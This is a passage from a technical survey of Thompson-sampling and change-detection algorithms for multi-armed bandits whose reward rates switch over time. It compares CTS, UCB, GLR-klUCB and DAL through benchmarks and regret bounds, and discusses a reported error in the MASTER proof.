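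| Algorithm | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Global-CTS2 | 0.443 | 0.031 |
| Global-CTS | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| PA-CTS2 | 0.505 | 0.028 |
| PA-CTS | 0.522 | 0.028 |
| UCB | 0.526 | 0.040 |
| Discounted UCB | 0.568 | 0.022 |
| Random choice | 0.800 | 0.001 |

Global-CTS2 came first, 0.083 ahead of UCB. If the runs were independent, that lead is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so it could be chance. The gap between Global-CTS and UCB is less than one standard error. UCB assumes that click rates never change, so these results suggest that the changes in the data were either small or hard to exploit. The score doesn't show how many clicks an algorithm lost, because it counts every wrong pick equally.

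The second source of data was seven years of prices for four currency pairs, recorded every two minutes. The agent's two arms were bets that the price would be higher or lower 100 ticks later. It got a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong or the price had not changed. Global-CTS made about 352,000 mistakes and the version with learned γ about 348,000, compared with 614,000 for UCB, 606,000 for Discounted UCB and 623,000 for random choice.

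The gap is large, but the set-up creates a pattern that a real trader couldn't use. As Mellor and Shapiro describe it, the agent gets its reward straight away, although the result of the bet depends on prices over the next 100 ticks. Consecutive bets share 99 of those ticks, so even if prices moved as a pure random walk, the winning direction would stay the same from one bet to the next about 95% of the time. An agent could be right that often by repeating a winning bet and reversing a losing one. With the same random prices, a trader who had to wait 100 ticks for the result would learn nothing useful from it, because the next bet would share no ticks with the old one.

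The test measures how quickly an algorithm reacts when the winning direction reverses, which in a random walk would happen every 22 steps on average. CTS reacted much faster than the two UCB methods, but this is not evidence that it can predict currency prices.

### Weighted averaging against an oracle

Alami and colleagues compared Global-CTS with their own method, which averages the Beta draws across runlength hypotheses instead of picking one. They simulated three arms that switched together every 1,000 rounds, three times per run, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They also included an oracle, an agent that knows the switching times and restarts ordinary Thompson sampling at each one, so no method that has to infer the switches can be expected to do better.

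Alami and colleagues report the results as regret curves, without numerical values. Global-CTS had lower regret than all the rivals, and the averaging method had lower regret still, close to the oracle's. Most of the rivals were versions of Exp3, which has to keep exploring heavily because it is built for rewards that an opponent may choose in advance. Alami and colleagues gave the rivals the settings that worked best in their experiments. One rival, Rexp3, restarts at fixed intervals, which they set to 1,000 rounds, the true time between switches. It still did worse than Global-CTS, which had to find the switches itself.

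Alami and colleagues found the same ranking when the arms switched independently. This is surprising, because averaging can make an agent miss an improvement in an arm it has stopped playing. That weakness should matter most over long stretches with many arms. In a short run with three arms, the arm the agent currently prefers will often get worse soon, and the agent then has to try the others anyway. Their results don't establish how averaging would perform in Mellor and Shapiro's runs of a million steps.

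They also limited the number of hypotheses in the averaging method by deleting the one with the lowest weight each round, and performance was stable for limits from 50 to 3,000. Like the results Caron and colleagues got on short simulated segments, this may not carry over to arms that switch only once in 10,000 steps. Performance also changed little when the assumed switching rate was far from the true one, which fits the calculation that the delay in detecting a switch depends on γ only through its logarithm.

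### Many arms that return to old values

In *BAM*, Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) proposed Bayes with Adaptive Memory, which chooses which past observations to use instead of keeping only the latest ones. Their bandit test included Mellor and Shapiro's scheme as a competitor. Each arm switched between a high and a low value at different times from the other arms, and the rewards had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They ran the test with 10 and with 50 arms, on five sets of arms and five random seeds each.

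Runlength-based Thompson sampling had low regret with 10 arms but did poorly with 50, which Nassar and colleagues attribute to it returning to the prior too often. Their own method, which combines adaptive memory with UCB, did best in both cases. They present these results only as a graph.

Every arm in the test returns to values the agent has already seen, which departs from the switching model and favours a method with a memory. The number of arms also matters. Nassar and colleagues set the switching rate to 0.016, the expected frequency of the switches. If each arm had its own runlength posterior, an agent that went through 50 arms in turn would come back to each one after 50 steps and put a 55% chance on it having switched since. The agent would know little about most arms most of the time, and some neglected arm would nearly always produce a high draw. Liu and colleagues showed the same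 weakness in their test with many short-lived coins.

UCB also did better than ordinary Thompson sampling in this test. Each arm's long-run average reward never changes, and Nassar and colleagues note that UCB finds the arm with the highest average. Ordinary Thompson sampling looks for the same arm but explores too little to estimate the averages well.

### Recent benchmarks

Few recent comparisons include CTS. In their 2020 work on sliding windows, Trovò and colleagues classed CTS as a heuristic without guarantees and tested their own method against frequentist algorithms instead. Google DeepMind researchers, who developed the nearest thing to a new runlength-based Thompson sampler, did not compare it with CTS either.

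*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes ActivePTW, an algorithm that divides time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two, each nested inside a block twice as long. In a run of about a million steps, only 21 of these blocks contain the current step. The agent keeps a probability for each of them, samples one block, samples a reward rate for every arm using the data in that block, and plays the arm with the highest rate. ActivePTW selects arms in the same way as Global-CTS, but it considers 21 possible starting points instead of one per step, and it needs no switching rate.

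Veness and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mellor and Shapiro's global model, in which all arms' reward probabilities are redrawn from a uniform distribution at random intervals, in runs of up to a million steps. It generally had the lowest regret, beating even a sliding-window UCB whose window equalled the true average gap between switches. Plain UCB did best when there were many arms and frequent switches. On five arms that never changed, the algorithm did almost exactly as well as ordinary Thompson sampling.

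Veness and colleagues also designed a test to defeat ActivePTW. One of ten arms starts with an average reward of 0.2 and the rest with 0.1. Halfway through, one of the worse arms jumps to 0.8. The original best arm stays at 0.2, so playing it doesn't reveal the change. ActivePTW did about as badly as ordinary Thompson sampling until the researchers added forced random plays.

PA-CTS should do better in this case because it retries neglected arms without forced exploration. With γ at one in ten thousand and a best arm whose mean reward is only 0.2, it would retry each poor arm after about 160 steps, and would probably find the new best arm within a few hundred steps of the jump. These retries would take up roughly one step in 18 during the first half. These figures are calculated, and nobody appears to have run the test.

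The one recent benchmark that includes CTS is by Gulati and colleagues, who compared 17 methods on nine kinds of changing environment taken from earlier papers, including smooth cycles, random drift, temporary shocks, and both global and per-arm switching. Each kind had a small version with 4 arms and 2,500 rounds and a large one with 32 arms and 20,000 rounds, for a total of 18 settings with 250 runs each. They wrote all the implementations themselves and did not tune any method on the results. The table shows the average regret per step and the average rank over the 18 settings for some of the methods.

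| Method | Regret, 4 arms | Regret, 32 arms | Regret, overall | Average rank of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLR-klUCB (detects and restarts) | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 3.1 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 3.8 |
| M-UCB (detects and restarts) | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 4.7 |
| Discounted UCB | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 5.7 |
| Global-CTS | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 5.8 |
| Sliding-window Thompson sampling | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 8.4 |
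| Discounted Thompson sampling | 0.134 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 9.7 |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 15.1 |

Global-CTS had the lowest regret of the Thompson sampling methods, about half that of ordinary Thompson sampling. Mellor and Shapiro's tests did not include this comparison, and it suggests that tracking the runlength helps. But four UCB methods ranked higher, and sliding-window UCB had 14% less regret than Global-CTS. Discounted UCB, which Global-CTS had easily beaten under global switching, did slightly better overall here, though it did worse with 32 arms.

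These environments change much faster than the ones Mellor and Shapiro simulated. In the global-switching environments with 4 arms, a switch comes every 50 rounds on average, and even the best methods lose about 0.1 per step. Global-CTS lost 0.006 per step when switches came once in 10,000. Mellor and Shapiro had published no recommended switching rate for Global-CTS, so Gulati and colleagues had to choose one, and they don't report its value. They also don't include PA-CTS in the benchmark or break down the scores of Global-CTS by kind of environment, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether Global-CTS still leads when all the arms switch together.

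## What has been proved, and detectors that restart the bandit

A regret bound limits how much reward an algorithm can lose in every environment of a given kind, while a simulation measures the loss only in the environments simulated. For a bandit with K arms, T steps and S switches, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{KTS}$. Several algorithms that restart after detecting a switch come close to this, at least when the switches are easy to detect. Researchers have proved much less about CTS.

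### Why the square root

Suppose a run of a million steps splits into 100 stretches of 10,000 steps. In each stretch, four of the five arms pay 0.5 and the fifth pays 0.522. The agent needs roughly 1/0.022², or 2,000, plays of an arm to tell the two rates apart, and trying all five arms that often takes up the whole stretch. So it loses about 0.022 on most steps, or around 220 rewards per stretch and 22,000 in total. A bigger gap would be easier to find, and a smaller one would cost less per step. In general, the worst gap for a stretch of n steps is about $\sqrt{K/n}$, which costs $\sqrt{Kn}$ per stretch, and

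$$S\sqrt{K\,\frac{T}{S}} = \sqrt{KTS}$$

These figures ignore constant factors. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) use the same division into stretches for Markov decision processes, where the agent's actions also change its state. In each stretch, they make the best option the one the algorithm would try least.

Global-CTS lost only about 5,900 rewards in Mellor and Shapiro's global-switching test, which had a similar number of steps and switches. This does not contradict the bound, which concerns the worst case. In their test, the rates were drawn uniformly and the best arm usually had a clear lead.

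### What is known about CTS itself

Mellor and Shapiro published CTS without a regret bound, and its analysis was still open five years later. The usual proof for a restarting algorithm treats the steps before and after the restart separately, because the algorithm uses misleading data until it restarts and the standard theory for fixed rates applies from then on. CTS never restarts, so its analysis can't be divided this way. After a switch, it draws an outdated runlength with some probability at each step, and that probability depends on past rewards, which depend on its own earlier random choices.

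The weights are also hard to analyze. A new hypothesis starts with γ times the total weight of all the hypotheses before it, and that total is a sum over every possible history of earlier switches. The recursion computes the sum efficiently, but a proof has to bound it. Alami and colleagues show in their 2020 paper on the restarted detector that the number of terms doubles at every step.

Min and Russo avoid both difficulties. Their bound for exact Thompson sampling is

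$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K\,\bar H}$$

where σ measures the reward noise (1/2 for rewards of 0 or 1) and $\bar H$ is the entropy rate of the best-arm sequence, which is the average information per step needed to record which arm is best. The proof limits how much regret the agent can pay for each unit of information about that sequence. Since the sequence contains only $\bar H$ units per step, the total regret is limited as well, and the proof never has to say when the agent noticed a switch.

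The bound applies to exact Global-CTS, which is Thompson sampling for the global-switching model. With five arms and γ = 1/10,000, the best arm changes on 0.008% of steps, $\bar H$ is about 0.00095, and the bound is 0.049 per step. Over a million steps, this limits the expected loss to 49,000 rewards, about eight times what Global-CTS lost in simulation and a seventh of what random choice loses.

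This bound partly answers the question, but it averages over the environments that the model generates and requires the right γ, the right prior and an exact posterior. The version that Mellor and Shapiro ran keeps a limited number of hypotheses, and resampling disturbs the match between the agent's choices and its beliefs. There seems to be no bound for that version, for a wrong γ, or for a fixed sequence of rates chosen to be difficult.

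### A Bayesian detector that restarts

Alami and colleagues took a different route in 2020 and changed the recursion until they could analyse it. Write P(a..b) for the probability of rewards a to b if they form a single run with a uniform prior, which is s!f!/(n+1)! for s successes and f failures in n rewards. Let r be the step of the last restart. The restarted detector then works like this:

1. The full history since r gets the score P(r..t).
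2. Every later starting point s gets the score η × P(r..s−1) × P(s..t), where η is a penalty that replaces γ.
3. If any starting point scores higher than the full history, the detector declares a switch, deletes every hypothesis and starts again at step t + 1.

The original recursion would have a sum over all earlier histories in place of the factor P(r..s−1). The detector simplifies this by keeping only the history with no switch since r, which leaves one term that is easy to bound.

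Suppose an arm has 800 successes and 200 failures since the last restart, the latest reward was a success, and η is 1/n, where n is the number of rewards since r. Then it gives only failures. After five of them, splitting the history just before the first failure in this run makes the rewards 493 times as probable as not splitting it, but a restart requires a ratio above 1,005. After six, the ratio is 2,067 and the detector restarts. It also deletes the six failures, although they are valid data if the switch happened at that split.

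Alami and colleagues prove two things about this rule. If η is small enough, the chance of any false alarm before the next real switch is at most δ. If η is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the detector notices a switch within a delay that, after a long record, is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the size of the jump in the reward rate. The delay shrinks as the jump grows and as the record before the switch lengthens. For comparison, any detector with false-alarm probability δ needs about ln(1/δ)/D steps on average, where D is the divergence of the new rate from the old one, as in the section on the switching rate. D is at least 2Δ². The two are close for large jumps, at 0.83 and 0.72 for a fall from 0.8 to 0.2. They are far apart for rare events. If an advertisement's click rate falls from 4% to 1%, D is about nine times 2Δ², so the guaranteed delay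 is much longer than the theoretical minimum.

The paper recommends η = 1/n and uses it in all its experiments. It claims that this value satisfies the false-alarm theorem, but the printed condition requires η to be less than 1/(50n) for every δ. The paper's asymptotic formula also implies that, with η = 1/n, the delay grows more slowly than ln(1/δ), which the lower bound rules out for any detector that keeps false alarms below δ. With 1,000 earlier rewards and a 5% limit on false alarms, detecting a fall in mean reward from 0.8 to 0.2 would take about 27 plays with a value of η that satisfies the condition, compared with about 10 with η = 1/n.

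In simulations with 2,500 combinations of jump size and record length, the restarted detector was slightly faster than both the original recursion and an improved likelihood-ratio test. The test sometimes missed small jumps that the restarted detector found. The comparison with the original slightly favored the restarted detector, which needed less evidence for a new hypothesis because its penalty 1/n was about 1/1,000 or larger, while the original used γ = 1/5,000. In a run with switches at steps 301, 701 and 1,051, the two methods' estimates were almost identical.

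### From a detector to a regret bound

*Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) applies the restarted detector to a bandit problem shared by several agents. Alami applied it to the ordinary bandit in *Bayesian Change-Point Detection for Bandit Feedback in Non-stationary Environments* (2023). Alami's agent plays the arm with the highest index, such as an estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and resets the indices whenever the detector detects a switch. The regret bound has order $\sqrt{KTS}$, which matches the lower bound. The paper reports lower regret on simulated 0-or-1 rewards and on Yahoo click data.

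*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) combines a bandit algorithm for fixed rates with a change detector in a modular way, and its analysis shows how such a bound arises. If the detector rarely raises a false alarm, the remaining regret has three sources. The first is the learner's ordinary regret between switches, which adds up to $\sqrt{KTS}$ over S stretches. The second is the regret from playing with outdated data after each switch, until the detector reacts. The third is the regret from sometimes playing arms that currently look bad, which the learner must do to give the detector data on them.

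Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, arrive at a bound in which two of these costs are visible:

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(D_{\max}\,O\sqrt{A\,T\,S\,\ln(T/\delta)} \;+\; \frac{S\,\ln(S/\delta)}{\min \text{KL}}\right)$$

O is the number of states, A the number of actions, and $D_{\max}$ the longest average time needed to get from one state to another. The left-hand term is the regret from learning. The right-hand term is the number of switches times the delay in detecting the hardest one, where min KL is the smallest divergence between the old and new behaviour. This term grows as the least noticeable switch gets smaller. Most guarantees for detectors depend in some way on how noticeable the switches are.

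### Why the agent has to play bad arms on purpose

A good algorithm for fixed rates soon plays inferior arms only rarely, so it is slow to detect when one improves. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a theorem from Lattimore and Szepesvári's bandit textbook that quantifies this for two arms. If an algorithm has regret R on a problem with fixed rates, and R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then for large T there is a version of the problem with at most two switches on which its regret is at least T/(22R).

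An algorithm with regret of about ln T on fixed rates therefore has regret of something like T/ln T on some problem with two switches. To keep regret with switches at the order of $\sqrt{T}$, the algorithm must accept regret of about that order even if nothing ever changes. This regret comes from extra plays of bad arms, which guard against switches, and the theorem gives a lower bound on it. In PA-CTS, the extra plays are the retries that its idle update produces.

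If the agent devotes a share f of its plays to forced exploration, those plays add at most fT to the regret. Each arm gets a forced play about every K/f steps, so a detector that needs m rewards from the changed arm takes about mK/f steps to detect a switch. Over S switches, these delays add about SmK/f to the regret. The sum is smallest when f is about $\sqrt{SmK/T}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{SmKT}$. Since m is about ln T for a clear switch, this is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. But the agent must know S in advance to choose this f.

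Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, remove that requirement by exploring less often the longer the method goes without an alarm. The method plays every arm once per session, and the sessions start at times that grow like the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. A stretch of n steps therefore contains about $\sqrt{n}$ forced plays (times a tuning constant), and S stretches contain at most about $\sqrt{ST}$ in total, whatever S turns out to be. Their setting is harder than the one here because each arm has a state that keeps changing whether or not the agent plays it. In their simulations, regret came close to that of an oracle that restarts at the true switches.

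### GLR-klUCB

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combine forced exploration with two standard tools. klUCB plays the arm with the highest reward rate that is still plausible given its record, using the divergence D to decide what is plausible. The other tool is the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which asks of each arm's rewards whether two rates fit them much better than one. For a split after reward k out of n, the statistic is

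$$k\,D(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,D(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})$$

where each $\hat\mu$ is the average reward over the rewards shown. The test raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold for any split.

The GLR test is close to the restarted Bayesian rule. It uses the best-fitting rates, while the Bayesian rule averages over all possible rates, which builds in a penalty for having to learn a new rate. A common practical threshold for the GLR test is $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$. With δ = 1/1,000, the arm with 800 successes and 200 failures would need 11 failures in a row to set off the test. The Bayesian rule needs six with η = 1/n, and the runlength posterior puts more than half its weight on a switch after seven if γ = 1/10,000.

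The test doesn't require knowing the arms' reward rates. Besson and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{KTS\ln T}$ on "easy" instances, where enough time passes between switches. GLR-klUCB had the best average rank among the methods listed in the previous section from Gulati and colleagues' benchmark.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* notes that analyses of this kind assume every switch is large enough to detect with high probability. AdSwitch, a 2019 algorithm that schedules extra plays of arms it has ruled out, reaches the best possible rate without that assumption and without knowing the number of switches. Li and colleagues describe its detection scheme as substantially more complex and note that it was presented without experiments.

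### Detection Augmented Learning

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, turn this approach into a wrapper for almost any bandit algorithm. Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) repeatedly plays each arm in a chosen set once, then lets the wrapped algorithm run for a long stretch. A detector compares earlier and later rewards from these forced plays. When the detector finds a change, DAL resets the algorithm and clears the detector's records.

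The chosen set can be small if the arms' rewards are related. If each reward rate is a linear function of ten known features, sampling ten suitable arms is enough to reveal any change, even if there are a hundred arms. The set has to contain every arm if the arms are unrelated.

Like Li and colleagues' method, DAL doesn't need to know S. After k − 1 restarts, with K unrelated arms, it spends on forced plays a share of

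$$f_k = \frac{\sqrt{kK}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\ln^2 T}$$

so it explores more often as it finds more switches. The resulting regret bound adds the wrapped algorithm's own regret over S + 1 equal stretches to an exploration term of order $\sqrt{KTS}$, ignoring logarithms. In eight of the twelve cases that the paper lists, this improves on the best earlier bound, and in the other four it equals it.

The bound holds if every switch changes the average reward of some monitored arm by a detectable amount and the detector has enough time between switches to collect its data. The second condition is hard to meet. With ten arms and T = 50,000, by the formula, the next round of forced plays comes about 166,000 steps after the first, beyond the end of the run. Even if the detector needed only ln T forced rewards per arm before the first switch, the run would need at least about five billion steps for the condition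 to hold.

Gerogiannis and colleagues did not impose the condition in their experiments. When the number of arms was finite, they used a variant whose detector also examines the wrapped algorithm's own plays. Given the schedule, most detections there probably came from those plays. Both the theorem and the experiments support the method, but the theorem doesn't explain the experimental results.

Those results are strong, however. The simulations covered nine kinds of bandit problem over 50,000 steps, with about 9, 76 or 660 switches per run, and also with gradual drift. DAL generally had the lowest regret, and its lead was largest when the stretches between switches were long. On nine real data sets, including Yahoo clicks, stock prices and sensor readings, it was best or close to best. The comparison did not include CTS, and none of the simulated problems was the kind Mellor and Shapiro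 designed CTS for, a plain bandit whose arms are unrelated and whose rewards are 0 or 1.

The drift results are more mixed. The main competing algorithm was WeightUCB, which discounts old data and was given the actual amount of drift in the rates in advance. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one reward model and 3.4 times in another. When the drift was fast, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three models.

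A detector that relies on forced plays alone can miss many switches. In another test, using 50,000-step runs with an average of 9.3 switches, the detector found only 5.1 of them and took an average of 1,624 steps to find each one. (The forced plays must have been more frequent here than the formula above allows.) A version that chose its forced plays adaptively, favouring arms that already showed some evidence of change, found 6.3 switches with an average delay of 1,030 steps. Its regret was nearly the same as the first version's in these runs, but 13% lower in runs of a million steps.

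### The error in MASTER's proof

The closest alternative to DAL is MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER also wraps another algorithm, but it detects changes by checking whether that algorithm's regret exceeds its theoretical bound. Gerogiannis and colleagues compare DAL with MASTER only in experiments, because an error invalidates the published proof of MASTER's regret bound.

They cite the DARLING paper, which three of them wrote earlier in 2026. MASTER decides at random when to run several copies of the wrapped algorithm. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, a lemma in its analysis needs the probability of these random decisions given that some event has happened, but uses their unconditional probability instead. This is like saying that the first of two fair coins landed heads with probability 1/2 when at least one is known to have landed heads, although the correct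 probability is 2/3. They report that the lemma still fails if the condition is dropped, because the probability still differs from the published one, and that they know of no way to repair the proof. The rest of the regret analysis depends on this lemma.

An error in a proof doesn't show that the bound is false, and the researchers who found this one are developing competing methods. They also calculate that MASTER's test could not raise an alarm before about 10¹⁹ episodes in the Markov decision processes they studied, so it would never restart in any realistic run.

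### Switches that come too close together

Most of these guarantees assume that the detector finds each switch before the next one arrives. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) shows that reliable detection is impossible without some such assumption. The squared jump times the number of plays between switches, divided by the noise variance, has to exceed roughly ln(1/δ). For 0-or-1 rewards with a mean near 0.5, jumps of 0.1 and δ = 1%, switches would have to be at least about 115 plays apart, up to a constant factor.

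In *The Cost of Learning under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) examine what happens when a detector misses a switch. They track a changing average from a single stream of data, with no choice of arms. A standard detector compares recent data with everything since its last alarm. If it has missed a switch, that older data mixes two averages. This can hide the next switch, and missing that one makes the mixing worse. They call this endogenous confounding.

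Suppose an arm's mean reward is 0.3 for 40 plays, 0.7 for the next 40, and then 0.4. If the detector misses the jump to 0.7, it averages all 80 plays and compares new rewards with about 0.5. The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 then looks like a drop of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Because evidence grows with the square of the gap, each new play provides about a ninth as much evidence of the change.

Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM, is designed to ignore jumps that are small or brief, because missing them does little harm. It finds the split that best separates older from newer data and restarts when the difference between the two averages exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with the length of the record. In the example, the estimate is initially off by 0.1, but the error shrinks as new plays are added to the 80 old ones, and the squared error adds up to only about 0.8 however long the rate stays at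 0.4.

The proof relies on the fact that a switch the algorithm has missed can't have produced much evidence, so it can't have contaminated the reference by much. Total squared error therefore grows no faster than (S + 1) ln T, which nearly matches a lower bound. The proof doesn't require a minimum size or spacing for the switches. In simulations with five switches, error grew with ln T as predicted, and one run missed two switches in a row but still detected a later one.

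A bandit's loss on each play is the gap between the chosen arm and the best one, so small gaps count for more than they would under squared error. An arm that is 0.05 worse than the best adds a loss of 0.05 per play, whereas the squared gap is only 0.0025. Gafni and colleagues point out that for a loss proportional to the error itself, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{ST}$, as for bandits.

### Could this mislead a runlength posterior?

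It could, within limits. In the example, there are 12 successes in the first 40 plays and 28 in the next 40, and γ is one in ten thousand. When the second switch arrives, the correct hypothesis, that the current run began after play 40, has between 1% and 2% of the weight. The hypothesis that the run covers all 80 plays still has most of the weight, and its counts mix the two rates.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the recursion. Label the three stretches of data 1, 2 and 3, and write $P_{12}$ for the probability of stretches 1 and 2 as a single run. The evidence for the later switch, measured against the mixed history, is then

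$$\ln\frac{P_{12}P_3}{P_{123}} = \ln\frac{P_2P_3}{P_{23}} + \ln\frac{P_1P_{23}}{P_{123}} - \ln\frac{P_1P_2}{P_{12}}$$

The term after the equals sign is the evidence the agent would have if it knew about the earlier switch. The last term is the evidence for the earlier switch when the later one happened. If the agent had missed the earlier switch, that evidence was less than ln(1/γ), or 9.2. The middle term can subtract a little more, because the agent has to learn the new run's rate. So a missed switch can reduce the evidence for a later one by about as much as the posterior needs to accept one switch. For a large fall, making up that evidence would take about 11 extra plays, roughly doubling the delay. Gafni and colleagues' limit for their own algorithm has the same logarithmic form.

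The posterior also has two protections that a detector with a threshold lacks. First, it keeps hypotheses that start after the earlier switch, whose counts exclude rewards from before it, and the agent sometimes draws one of them before the evidence is conclusive. Second, the idle update of PA-CTS moves weight back to the prior even when an arm has given too few rewards to reveal its switches. DAL's detector counts only the rewards it receives, so an arm's last ten forced plays would carry the same weight whether they were spread over a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

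If the list of hypotheses is limited, the agent may lose those that began at the missed switch, and for a while the only older hypotheses left would mix rewards from before and after it. The restarted Bayesian detector keeps all its hypotheses between alarms, but it acts on the full history until one of them outweighs the others, so a missed switch would mislead it more than it would mislead CTS. These conclusions come from calculations. Nobody seems to have run either method on a sequence of switches designed to cause this failure.
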